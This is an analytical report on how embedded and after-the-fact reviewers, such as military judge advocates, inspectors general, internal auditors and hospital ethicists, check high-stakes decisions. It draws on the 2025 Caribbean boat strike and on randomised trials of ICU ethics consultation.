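# Embedded and after-the-fact legal and ethical review of high-stakes decisions

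## What distinguishes embedded review from after-the-fact review?

Organisations that make dangerous decisions, such as whom to bomb, when to stop treating a patient or whether to release an AI model, often appoint someone to review those decisions on legal or ethical grounds. In embedded review, the reviewer works inside the process and gives an opinion before anyone carries out the decision. After-the-fact review starts once the organisation has acted. Armies, hospitals and companies use both. Which one they choose for a decision affects how many errors they catch and how easily reviewers come to serve the people they review.

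One American military operation received both embedded and after-the-fact review. On 2 September 2025, special operations forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean that the government accused of smuggling drugs. Admiral Frank Bradley ran the mission from Fort Bragg in North Carolina, with his command's senior judge advocate, a uniformed military lawyer, in the room. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025), he consulted her before the first strike and again during the roughly 45 minutes in which two survivors clung to the wreck. He then ordered the strike that killed them. Her exact advice is not public, but an unnamed member of Congress told the outlet that Bradley said in a classified briefing that she had found the second strike lawful.

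The other reviewer, the Pentagon's inspector general, became involved more than eight months later. An inspector general audits and investigates a government department from within, with legal protections of independence. A memorandum of 11 May announced the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), which aims to determine whether the forces striking boats in the region followed the military's standard six-phase targeting procedure. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Finley (2026), in *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America*, reported that the office acted on its own initiative, gave no completion date and will not examine whether the strikes were legal.

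The lawyer and the inspectors review decisions at different times, answer to different people and see different evidence. In this case they also address different questions, since hers was about law and theirs is about procedure.

### Five dimensions of placement

People who argue about a reviewer's "placement" usually mean several things at once, and it helps to separate five of them: when the reviewer speaks, where they sit, who hires and promotes them, what they can see, and whether they can hold up the decision or only advise on it.

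The timing of a review determines what its findings can still change and limits how much checking is possible. A lawyer may have weeks to review a planned strike but only seconds for an urgent one. The line between embedded and after-the-fact review is less clear for AI systems, because developers keep changing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining periodic deep assessments with reviews triggered by new releases and with continuous monitoring, because an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

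A reviewer may work in the operations room, the ward or the plant, or in an office somewhere else. Reviewers on site hear things that never get written in a file, and they can work there without being employed by the people they review. Resident reviewers, for example, work inside the process, but a separate body hires, pays and promotes them. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run such a scheme since 1978 and keeps at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The inspectors visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and ask employees about safety concerns. They report significant problems to both the plant's operators and their own managers at the NRC.

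A reviewer's reporting line is the chain of people who appoint, pay, assess and can remove the reviewer. A judge advocate has something like two. The senior lawyer in a command belongs to the commander's staff, while the services' top lawyers recruit and train the legal corps and give no operational advice to commanders in the field (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, 2025). Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, no officer or employee of the Department of Defense may interfere with the independent legal advice that Army judge advocates give to commanders. That rule protects the advice but does less to protect the lawyer's posting. Todd Huntley, a former Navy judge advocate, told The Intercept that a lawyer whom the commander sees as always refusing would typically move to another role. This is one practitioner's judgement, not based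 on a count of cases, but a ban on interference would not obviously prevent the pressure he describes.

Reviewers' access varies just as much. The Pentagon's inspector general has a statutory right of access to any personnel and materials the office judges necessary. A federal rule, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, requires nuclear plant owners to give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. In August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Air Force's inspector general examined the data the strike team had at the time, along with the team's communications, and presented his findings about two months after the strike, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

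Reviewers without such rights depend on what the organisation chooses to release. Senator Jack Reed complained in December 2025 that Pentagon officials had spent months briefing Congress on the September boat strike without mentioning the two survivors, and that legislators learned of them from the press. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on non-public information.

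Finally, a reviewer may have the power to hold, which is the authority to delay or stop a decision. Judge advocates formally lack it. Baker and colleagues quote the usual formula, "JAGs advise; commanders decide", and base it on the commander's responsibility for everything the unit does, whatever the lawyers advised. But in practice commanders often ask their lawyers "can we go ahead?", as if seeking permission, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* by Craig Jones, a geographer who interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel. Jones also documents a case in Afghanistan where a lawyer warned clearly against striking a convoy because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander disregarded the advice, the lawyer could not stop the strike, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying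 civilians.

The table below compares six kinds of reviewer on all five dimensions. Two have not come up yet. A hospital ethicist provides clinical ethics consultation, a service that helps staff, patients and families with disputed treatment decisions. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, belief or system to find its faults. The entries describe the usual arrangement, though some hospitals, companies and commands depart from it.

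| Reviewer | When they speak | Where they sit | Who hires and promotes them | What they can see | Power to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge advocate | Before a strike, sometimes with only seconds to answer | On the commander's staff | The armed forces, with a separate legal corps | The commander's intelligence, as far as time allows | None formally, though commanders may treat advice as permission |
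| Hospital ethicist | Before or during a disputed treatment | In the hospital | Usually the hospital | The patient's record, plus talks with staff and family | Usually none |
| Red team inside an operation | Before a plan goes ahead, or while it runs | Beside the planners | The organisation's leaders | The plan, and whatever the leaders share | Usually none |
| Inspector general | Mostly afterwards | In the department, outside the chain of command | For the largest federal departments, the president with the Senate's consent | Whatever the office judges necessary, by law | None; the office reports and recommends |
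| Outside auditor | Usually afterwards, sometimes before a release | In a separate firm | The firm, though the audited organisation often pays it | What a contract or the law opens up | None over the decision, but can refuse to endorse the result |
| Resident reviewer (nuclear inspector) | Throughout daily operations | At the plant | The regulator | What plant employees can see | None alone; the regulator can take enforcement action |

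Timing and independence vary separately, both in this table and outside it. A drug regulator that examines a medicine before sale is conducting outside pre-decision review. Employees often review after the event. For example, a Department of the Army reviewer examined the handling of a 2019 strike and found failures to comply with policy and no evidence that anyone had meant to conceal a decision. The same person can also review both before and after a decision, since the lawyers Jones studied take part in targeting from planning through to investigation after the strike.

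Separate audit means examination by a unit or firm that takes no part in the decisions and does not report to those who make them. It usually happens late, which makes its results hard to compare with those of embedded review. If separate auditors find more faults than embedded lawyers do, the cause could be their independence, the extra time, or their knowledge of how the decisions turned out.

### The Three Lines Model

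Companies have a standard scheme for dividing this work. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body for people who audit their own employers, set it out in *The Three Lines Model*, a 2020 revision of a framework then more than twenty years old. The first line is the managers and staff who provide the product or service and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line, which includes compliance officers and risk managers, offers specialist help with those risks and challenges how the first line manages them. The third line, internal audit, examines how well the other two are working and is accountable to the governing body that oversees management, usually a board of directors.

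The most important boundary in the model is between the second line and the third. A chief risk officer can gain some independence by reporting directly to the board, but the IIA still counts that officer as part of management, because people in second-line roles may set the policies and limits that an auditor would later judge. Nobody can give an independent opinion of something they are responsible for. If internal auditors take on management tasks like these, someone else has to audit that work.

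Under this scheme, a judge advocate looks like a second-line specialist and an inspector general like the third line. The model sorts reviewers by responsibility and reporting line and does not specify when they act. The IIA states that the numbering implies no sequence and that all the roles operate at the same time, so an internal auditor may advise on a project that has not yet begun. The IIA published a replacement, one of its *Statements of Position*, on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new text keeps the core structure and expands on accountability and independence.

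The IIA represents internal auditors, and its description of them as "fully independent" deserves some scepticism. They remain employees, although a board committee may oversee their hiring, firing and pay. The institute counts it as an advantage that they are "vested in the organization and its success", but this could equally be a risk. It also concedes that internal audit in government often reports to the head of the department, frequently without a genuinely independent audit committee.

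### Misses, false alarms and capture

A reviewer can err by letting a bad decision through (a miss) or by stopping or delaying a good one (a false alarm). If an evaluation counted only misses, a reviewer who objected to everything would score best.

Suppose a proposed decision has probability *p* of being bad, letting a bad decision through does harm *M*, and holding a good one does harm *F*. Holding the decision does less harm on average than letting it through when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the reviewer should hold only decisions that are more likely bad than good. If letting a bad decision through is nineteen times as harmful as holding a good one, the reviewer should hold any decision with more than a 5 per cent chance of being bad.

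These definitions fit after-the-fact reviewers less well. Such reviewers cannot stop a decision that has already been carried out, so their errors do harm by influencing later decisions. An inspector who wrongly approves a strike makes the next bad strike easier, and one who wrongly condemns a strike may make commanders too cautious.

A reviewer is captured when they serve the interests of the people they review, through pressure, dependence, familiarity or selection. Each of these causes depends on a different aspect of the reviewer's position. Familiarity comes mostly from working alongside the people under review. In the early years of the resident inspector programme at nuclear plants, Congress asked for a report on the inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded that one of Congress's two concerns was that inspectors might lose their objectivity through frequent contact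 with plant staff. The NRC now limits inspectors to seven years at any one plant, discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose earlier relationships.

Physically separating reviewers from the people they review would address familiarity but not the other ways reviewers can lose their independence. An outside auditor depends on the client who pays the bill, and a client free to choose among auditors can pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AI auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable firm.

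How much this difference matters depends on whether anyone can undo the decision. A company can restate its accounts after an audit. It can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose files the public has already downloaded. Irreversibility raises *M* in the formula, so a hold makes sense at a lower level of doubt. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a committee deliberates, and this raises *F*.

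After an irreversible act, a finding can help only in later cases. Nothing the inspector general concludes can help the two men on the wreck. The boat strikes continued, and had killed at least 193 people in total by the time Finley reported the new evaluation in May 2026, and at least 240 by 10 November, when the defence secretary again called them lawful, according to Roza (2026), in *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*. The treatment of survivors had apparently changed long before the inspectors began. In October 2025 American forces rescued two survivors of one strike and alerted the Mexican Navy to a survivor of another, The Intercept reported. It is not known whether a lawyer's advice, the public outcry or something else caused the change.

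## How do legal advisers work inside military targeting?

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on the law of war. The article defines neither phrase and does not require commanders to take the advice. Jones writes in *In good faith*, a 2021 article for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, that the committee regards the rule as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the protocol.

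The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The US requirement for "qualified legal advisers" comes instead from a Defense Department directive, which Just Security's *Can We Do This?* (2026) describes. British doctrine is stricter about the availability of legal advisers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) tells commanders to make sure they never deploy without access to a lawyer, and it shows a legal chain of command separate from the operational one.

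### From My Lai to the operations centre

Lawyers came late to targeting. An American judge advocate wrote that he and his colleagues were "a part of the overhead" in the Second World War. Craig Jones wrote for the Lieber Institute that lawyers in Vietnam could not enter the control rooms where officers chose targets for aircraft.

In 1968 American troops killed more than 300 civilians at My Lai. An Army investigation listed poor training in the laws of war among the causes. The Defense Department responded with a Law of War Program, under which lawyers helped train troops and draft rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how troops may use force.

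The other reason for the change, besides My Lai, was that many veterans believed legal limits had helped lose the war. Military lawyers answered that many of those limits had been political, and that the law gives armies rights as well as duties. In the following decades, they often had to correct commanders who assumed that a lawful action was illegal. So from the start, embedded lawyers were supposed to reduce needless restrictions as well as violations. The U.S. Air Force's *Legal Support to Operations* still says commanders should integrate lawyers for both purposes, so that orders don't unnecessarily restrict lawful actions or accidentally permit unlawful ones.

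The Gulf War of 1990–91 was the first major war in which lawyers systematically reviewed air targets, though some had done similar work in Panama in 1989. The Gulf War lawyers vetted planned targets in Iraq from a headquarters in Florida and from bunkers in Riyadh. General Colin Powell, then the most senior US military officer, said that lawyers "proved invaluable". But their position was not secure, and a prominent Air Force planner had a legal adviser removed from the targeting cell over what Jones calls a clash of personalities.

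After 2001, American commanders ran much of the air wars in Iraq and Afghanistan from an operations centre at Al Udeid air base in Qatar, where American and allied lawyers worked around the clock. The base moved the lawyers' sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor so that they were never more than a few minutes away. A former task-force lawyer described in War on the Rocks having a room off the operations centre and carrying a pager everywhere. Another told Jones that he had advised on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone.

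### A planned strike and an urgent one

American joint doctrine divides targeting into six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, matching weapons to them, obtaining the commander's decision, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Deliberate strikes, planned over days or longer, go through the phases in order. Dynamic strikes respond to events within minutes or hours, and staff do most of the same work in that time.

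Suppose planners want to bomb a warehouse in a city because they believe it holds rockets. Under Air Force doctrine, lawyers review the overall strategy well before anyone names the warehouse as a target, and they tell the commander which courses of action would break the law, national policy or the rules of engagement.

Once the warehouse appears on a draft target list, the lawyer asks whether it is a military target under the principle of distinction, which allows attacks on fighters and military objects but not on civilians and civilian objects. The answer depends on the intelligence about what is in the building, how recent that intelligence is and where it came from. The lawyer also checks whether the site has special protection, as cultural property does.

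The next test is proportionality, which requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. The lawyer relies on specialists who estimate how many people the blast might hurt. The law also requires precautions, so the lawyer may ask whether a smaller bomb or a strike at night would achieve the objective with less harm.

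There is no formula for "excessive", so two competent lawyers could reach different answers from the same estimate. This leaves room for the commander's hopes for the strike to influence the answer.

The lawyer then compares the plan with the rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law, and confirms that the officer approving the strike has the authority to approve it. If the lawyer finds no problem, the formal opinion may be as short as "no legal objection", the phrase used in one case that Jones describes. The commander then decides whether to strike. Lawyers also help draft the special instructions sent to aircrews with the day's orders, and commanders should consult the lawyers again if conditions change during the operation.

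Suppose a drone's camera shows armed men loading a truck outside a village. Under doctrine, the lawyer has much the same list of things to check: whether the identification is good enough, whether the data behind it are sufficient and accurate, whether the strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whether friendly troops are nearby, and whether the right officer has approved it. But the truck may leave in four minutes, and the Air Force tells its lawyers to give critical advice on such targets immediately. Jones found that staff still carry out the damage estimate and the proportionality analysis in dynamic strikes, but routinely cut them short.

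An extreme case was a special operations task force in Baghdad during the war against the Islamic State. Its commander cleared many thousands of strikes. For strikes that met certain criteria, he needed approval from his lawyers, aircraft controllers and other staff, who each had a table tennis paddle with one green side and one red side. He authorised the strike once every paddle showed green. An official who had worked there told Jones that this sometimes took seconds.

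These lawyers were formally only advisers, but in that room they had something close to the power to hold a strike, because the commander waited for their approval. They had almost no time to find a reason to object.

This matters because most strikes are now urgent. Jones, writing in 2021, says that about 85 per cent of targets in the American-led campaign against the Islamic State had been dynamic since it began in 2014. He also cites a Human Rights Watch investigation which found that time-sensitive strikes tend to kill more civilians than planned ones. Hurried legal review does not explain all of the difference. Urgent strikes often support troops under fire, with worse intelligence and less choice of weapon, which would raise the toll even with an excellent lawyer on hand.

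Under military doctrine, lawyers also have duties after a strike. If someone suspects a violation, the commander's own judge advocates review the information, help the commander judge whether it is credible, and advise on preserving evidence. A lawyer may therefore help assess a complaint about a strike that the same legal office cleared. Under the Three Lines Model, internal auditors would have to hand such a case to someone else.

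### When commanders want permission

Lawyers advise and commanders decide, but people often leave out a qualification to this rule. Baker and colleagues write that commanders decide "as between lawfully available options". On that reading, a commander may ignore a lawyer who calls a lawful strike unwise, but may not order an illegal one. Baker and colleagues therefore want judge advocates to distinguish legal advice from prudential advice. The qualification does not resolve cases where the commander disagrees with the lawyer about the law. In those cases, nothing stops the strike unless a superior steps in or a subordinate refuses the order.

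Jones interviewed mostly American and Israeli personnel and found that commanders often wanted permission from their legal advisers, and some wanted comfort. A senior Air Force lawyer said he felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders came to him for absolution. Another said his advice had an "almost divine power" to make a commander hesitate. The interviews suggest that open disagreement is not the usual problem.

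An influential legal adviser can prevent a bad strike, but can also make one easier to order. A commander who has doubts may drop them once the lawyer has no objection, even though the lawyer has only assessed whether the strike is legal. Jones concludes that legal advice can enable violence as well as restrain it. He warns against assuming that every military lawyer interprets the law in the way that best protects civilians.

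Advisers can also miss the decision altogether. Sometimes the lawyer is at the gym, on the far side of the base or busy with another strike. It also depends on the commander, who has wide discretion over how to use legal staff. Some commanders keep a lawyer beside them day and night, while others prefer to reach one by pager. Advisers told Jones that it was important to fit in and that they got into some meetings only by asking. A lawyer whom the staff dislike may hear about fewer strikes, which gives lawyers a reason to be agreeable apart from promotion.

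The Afghan convoy described earlier shows that legal advice can fail even when it arrives in time. The lawyer told Jones he had made it "crystal clear" that the strike should not go ahead, and that the commander "wanted to strike the convoy". If this account is accurate, the lawyer was present, understood the problem and spoke up, so more access or better training would not have changed the result. Only giving the lawyer the power to put the strike on hold, or having a commander more willing to listen, could have changed it.

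In *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), law professor Laura Dickinson examined which kinds of organisation make embedded lawyers effective. She interviewed American judge advocates about their service in Iraq and Afghanistan and used organisation theory to interpret their accounts. Lawyers seemed most likely to encourage compliance when they worked closely with the troops they advised, understood the rules and were committed to them, belonged to a hierarchy of their own, and had some influence over rewards or penalties for compliance.

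A lawyer who lives and works with a unit hears about plans early and earns its trust, but also comes to share its aims. The former task-force lawyer in War on the Rocks wrote that every decision "moved us linearly toward a singular end", the enemy's defeat. A separate legal corps counteracts this by giving the lawyer colleagues and superiors outside the unit. If Dickinson is right, moving lawyers out of the operations room to make them more independent would reduce their influence.

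Both studies depend heavily on what lawyers say about their own work. Lawyers are likely to remember the strikes they changed, and they may never learn of the ones that went ahead without them. The studies therefore give good evidence of how advice reaches a commander, but much weaker evidence of how often it changes the outcome.

### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

The commander in the Caribbean boat strike had far more time to consult than the staff in Baghdad did. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* puts the gap between the first and second strikes at 41 minutes, slightly less than the figure government sources and a senior lawmaker gave The Intercept.

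Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, was acting on an order from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to sink the boat, destroy the drugs and kill the people carrying them. Hegseth had approved planning that allowed for follow-on strikes, according to a press report archived by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from military action. According to a CNN report also archived by Airwars, the boat had turned around before the first missile hit, apparently because the people aboard had seen an aircraft. The missile split the boat and killed nine people. Two men climbed onto the overturned hull and waved. Three more missiles killed them and sank the wreck.

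According to a Special Operations Command spokeswoman quoted by The Intercept, Bradley told members of Congress that he had asked his lawyer for advice during the strike before deciding what to do. The White House confirmed the second strike.

The content of her advice is much less certain. The only account comes from the anonymous lawmaker, who also said Bradley reported no objections from anyone in the room. The public therefore has her view at third hand, through Bradley, whose decision it would justify. The command would not discuss the briefing or make her available for interview. She may have objected, or written a memorandum of her concerns. The Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee said in December 2025 that he wanted to hear from the lawyer too, but six other lawmakers or congressional staff told The Intercept they knew of no briefing by her.

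The official defence begins with the claim that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would make the laws of war apply. The White House said the second strike was in self-defence and complied with those laws, PBS reported. Bradley told lawmakers on 4 December that the video feed suggested to him that the mission was not complete, because the damaged boat could have drifted, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Newswav. He also said it was unclear whether the men were surrendering or asking for help. An official familiar with his thinking told The Intercept that Bradley had not seen a "two-arm surrender". Bradley also denied that Hegseth had ordered him to kill survivors whatever the circumstances. Members of Congress who watched the video split along party lines. One defender of the strike said the survivors were trying to turn over a boat still loaded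 with drugs, according to a press report archived by Airwars.

Many specialists deny that there is an armed conflict. Without one, the ordinary law on killing applies, and Just Security's *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (2026) calls the strikes murder. The second strike poses a further problem even if the administration is right about the conflict. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual forbids attacks on people made helpless by shipwreck, and it gives firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a "clearly illegal" order. Todd Huntley, the former Navy judge advocate, told The Intercept that the case was so clear that subordinates probably could not use following orders as a defense. Another Just Security analysis concludes that, if the press reports are accurate, the second strike was unlawful whether or not the laws of war apply.

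The argument over the men's waving therefore matters little, because shipwrecked people do not have to surrender to be protected. They lose their protection if they carry on fighting, so the defence has to argue that trying to save a boat and its cargo counts as fighting, which is hard to argue about two men on an upturned hull. The survivors did not appear to have communications equipment, according to a Pentagon briefing described in NBC Palm Springs' *Military Strike That Killed Shipwrecked Survivors Sparks Legal and Political Outrage* (2025).

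More senior lawyers had already considered whether the campaign was legal before Bradley's lawyer was involved. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had consulted its general counsel and the legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*. It is unclear whether the services' top lawyers took part, and Hegseth had dismissed two of them that February. The Justice Department refuses to publish its opinion supporting the strikes. A lawyer in an operations room could hardly have reopened the question of the campaign's legality in 41 minutes, but the Pentagon's manual contained the answer to the narrower question of whether to fire on two shipwrecked men.

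A favourable legal opinion also helps protect the people who act on it. Just Security describes a Justice Department policy that in effect shields officials from prosecution if they acted in line with the department's legal advice, even if a later administration withdraws that advice. A command lawyer's advice would not trigger that policy, but a commander who has asked a lawyer is easier to defend than one who has not. An unfavourable opinion can make it riskier for everyone present to go on, even if the judge advocate has no power to put the strike on hold. The manual requires subordinates to refuse orders that they know to be illegal, and anyone who has just heard the command's lawyer call a strike illegal would find it hard to plead ignorance.

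It is unclear whether the legal review failed or the commander ignored it. If the lawyer approved the strike and the critics are right about the law, she let a bad decision through. If she objected, she did her job and the commander overruled her, as in Afghanistan. The anonymous account supports the first version, but the evidence that could settle the matter is still secret. Lawmakers were still demanding the unedited video in June 2026, according to *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Toropin, 2026).

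### Errors of fact, and strikes nobody counts

In the boat case, the important facts were visible on a screen and the dispute was about law. But in many strikes that kill civilians, the lawyer applies the law correctly to facts that turn out to be false, as may happen when analysts mistake an aid worker for a bomber. The 2021 Kabul strike began with a misidentified target.

Doctrine tells lawyers to consider whether target data are sufficient and accurate, and the lawyer in the Afghan convoy case objected because nobody had identified the target. But missing evidence is much easier to notice than wrong evidence. The lawyer usually watches the same video as the commander and reads the same analysts' reports, with no separate source to check them against. If the analysts have missed a family inside a house, the proportionality judgement will be wrong however carefully the lawyer makes it. Jones's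 interviewees were confident in the intelligence behind planned targets but often admitted serious gaps when the target was dynamic.

Nobody knows how many bad strikes lawyers prevent. The American armed forces do not appear to publish any count of the strikes that legal advisers stopped, delayed or changed, and neither Jones nor Dickinson tried to produce one. Without such a count, nobody can calculate how often lawyers miss an unlawful strike or hold up a lawful one.

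Even a complete log of refusals would be hard to interpret. Officers who have trained with lawyers may drop a doubtful target before proposing it, which would leave the lawyer with fewer strikes to refuse. Jones thinks legal training shapes targeting in this way even when no lawyer is present. A low number of refusals could therefore mean that the lawyers are very effective or that they approve everything. To tell the two apart, someone would have to recheck the facts and the law for a sample of proposed strikes, including those that never went ahead, with more time and better information than the lawyer had.

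## What does clinical ethics consultation change in hospitals?

The evidence on hospital ethics consultation is better than the evidence on military legal advice, most of which comes from the lawyers themselves. Since 2000, researchers have published at least four trials that randomly assigned intensive care patients to receive either a clinical ethics consultation or usual care.

Like a judge advocate, a hospital ethicist works inside the organisation, but the ethicist usually has days rather than minutes to give advice and can talk to the patient or relatives.

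### From a request to a recommendation

Suppose a man has spent nine days on a ventilator after a severe stroke. His daughter wants treatment to continue. His brother remembers him saying he would never want to live like this, and the nurses think the doctors are avoiding the subject. One of the nurses calls the ethics service.

The daughter or the brother could have called too. The *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (2014), which comes from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), defines consultation as a response to questions from patients, families, staff or anyone else involved. But staff make most of the requests. Ellen Fox and colleagues surveyed 600 American hospitals and found that at 56 per cent of them patients and families never request a consultation. In *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*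 (2014), Chen, Chu and colleagues studied three surgical intensive care units in Taipei, where the hospital encouraged nurses to call. Nurses made 37 of the 62 requests and doctors made the rest.

A single consultant, a small team or a committee may handle a case. The university hospital in Aachen, Germany, has a committee of 18 to 20 people, only some of whom have certified training in ethics consultation, according to *Is there a need for a clear advice?*. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* describes a team at the University of California, Irvine, that includes physicians, nurses, spiritual care staff and people from the legal and risk management office, which is also responsible for protecting the hospital from liability.

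The consultant first checks that the request raises an ethical question, then reads the patient's record, asks the doctors what they expect to happen and tries to find out what the patient wanted. In the largest of the trials, consultants explained the dispute in plain terms and drew on hospital policy, published consensus statements, statutes and case law, according to AHRQ, the federal health research agency that supported the work. They helped the parties act on any agreement they reached, and looked for a way to resolve the dispute if they didn't agree. They also wrote up each case and followed it afterwards.

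In the stroke patient's case, the consultant might discover that nobody has told the daughter how unlikely recovery is, and that she thinks agreeing to stop treatment would mean abandoning her father. After a meeting, the consultant might recommend continuing treatment for another week and then deciding again, or withdrawing the ventilator now. Many real consultations are less thorough. In Fox's survey, only about a third of hospitals had a usual practice of visiting the patient in every formal case, and more than half held no formal meeting in most cases.

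An ethics consultation's recommendation is normally not binding. Patients who can decide for themselves do, and otherwise a surrogate, usually a relative, decides with the doctors. In the Taipei trial, doctors could even decline a randomly assigned consultation. Ethicists without medical training find it harder to persuade the clinical team, according to Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?*, which draws on interviews with ethicists.

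### The randomised trials

Lawrence Schneiderman of the University of California, San Diego, led two of the four trials. The other two are the Taipei trial and the one reported in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013). Most of the figures below come from *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a 2019 review of all four trials by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence.

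| Trial | Who was eligible | Patients | Died in hospital, consultation v usual care | Intensive care stay with consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman and colleagues, 2000 | Patients in whose care nurses saw a conflict over values | 74, one centre | 60% v 60% | 9 days shorter among those who died |
| Schneiderman and colleagues, 2003 | The same | 551, seven hospitals | 63% v 58% | 1.4 days shorter among those who died |
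| Andereck and colleagues | Everyone after five days in intensive care | 384, one hospital | 32% v 25% | No difference among those who died |
| Chen and colleagues | Patients for whom a doctor or nurse asked for help | 62, one hospital | 79% v 72% | 13 days shorter among all patients |

The nine-day difference in Schneiderman's first trial is based on only about 42 deaths, and the plausible range is about one to 17 days. The seven-hospital trial is more informative. Among patients who died, those in the consultation group had spent an average of 8.7 days in hospital, compared with 11.6 days for the others, and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator (summarised in Nanavaty, *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*). Days of artificial feeding did not differ significantly.

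The seven-hospital trial reported a statistically significant reduction in intensive care stay. When the Cochrane reviewers recalculated the uncertainty, the plausible difference ranged from 3.4 days shorter to half a day longer. A few very long stays can distort the average, so the result depends partly on the method of analysis.

In the seven-hospital trial, 87 per cent of the doctors, nurses, patients and surrogates interviewed called consultation helpful. About 72 per cent of relatives agreed with the decision reached, compared with 81 per cent of staff. More than a quarter of both groups found the process stressful.

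Chen and colleagues measured agreement as well as length of stay. Staff and family reached a consensus on the goal of care for 85 per cent of patients assigned a consultation and 24 per cent of the others. Some of that gap may exist because the researchers defined consensus differently for each group. In the consultation group, they counted a consensus if the parties followed any of the options the ethicist had suggested. In the other group, staff and family had to agree on an option themselves.

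The length-of-stay result in Taipei has a similar weakness. The median hospital stay was 25 days with consultation and 70 without, but the median stay after the dispute began was 7 days with consultation and 21 without. Much of the 45-day gap therefore seems to predate the dispute, when an ethicist could not have affected it.

Andereck and colleagues tested proactive ethics consultation at a San Francisco hospital between 2007 and 2010. A trained bioethicist joined the care of every patient in the intervention group who had been in intensive care for five days, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem. The ethicist visited the patient and family, assessed their values, looked for open or hidden conflicts and followed the patient until discharge.

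The researchers found no measurable benefit from involving the ethicist. Patients who died had spent 23 days in hospital in the ethicist's group and 21 in the other group, with 11 days in intensive care in both. Time on a ventilator, artificial feeding and cost were also about the same. Relatives and surviving patients in the ethicist's group were, if anything, less satisfied with care (75 per cent gave high ratings, against 84 per cent in the other group), though the difference could be due to chance.

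The Cochrane reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome they examined. An earlier systematic review of 16 studies, which used a looser standard of evidence, had more favorable results. It associated consultation with more frequent consensus, according to *Clinical ethics consultations significantly reduce ICU length of stay* (Becker's Hospital Review). *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) covered 48 studies from many settings and found that researchers measured widely different things, seldom with validated tools.

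### What the trials count as success

Schneiderman's and Andereck's teams both wanted to reduce "nonbeneficial treatment". Andereck and colleagues defined it as life-sustaining treatment given to patients who had been in intensive care for five days and did not survive to discharge. This definition depends on the outcome, so if two identical patients each spend a week on a ventilator, the treatment counts as nonbeneficial only for the one who dies in the hospital.

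Nobody at the bedside can apply such a test. In Andereck's trial, 72 per cent of the patients survived to discharge, so a doctor who had stopped treating all of them on day five would have been wrong about most of them.

Treatment that fails may still be worth giving. A patient may want a small chance of recovery, or a family may need two days to bring relatives to the bedside, though the usual measure would count those days as waste. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for this reason, ethics teams at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, let families choose when to withdraw treatment.

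The measure can also make an error look like a success. If an ethicist persuaded a family to stop treatment and a patient who would have recovered died, that patient's short stay would lower the average among those who died. Only the death rate could reveal the mistake. The Cochrane reviewers pooled the four trials and estimated a 10 per cent higher risk of death in hospital with consultation, with a plausible range from 1 per cent lower to 23 per cent higher. This result is compatible with no effect, with harm, and with patients being allowed the death they wanted.

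Consultation probably brought some decisions forward in the seven-hospital trial, because extra deaths are unlikely to explain all of the shorter stays. Suppose consultation caused five additional deaths per hundred patients, all on day four, and did not affect the 58 who would have died anyway. The average stay among patients who died would fall from 11.6 days to 11.0. The actual average was 8.7, so on these assumptions the extra deaths account for only about a fifth of the difference.

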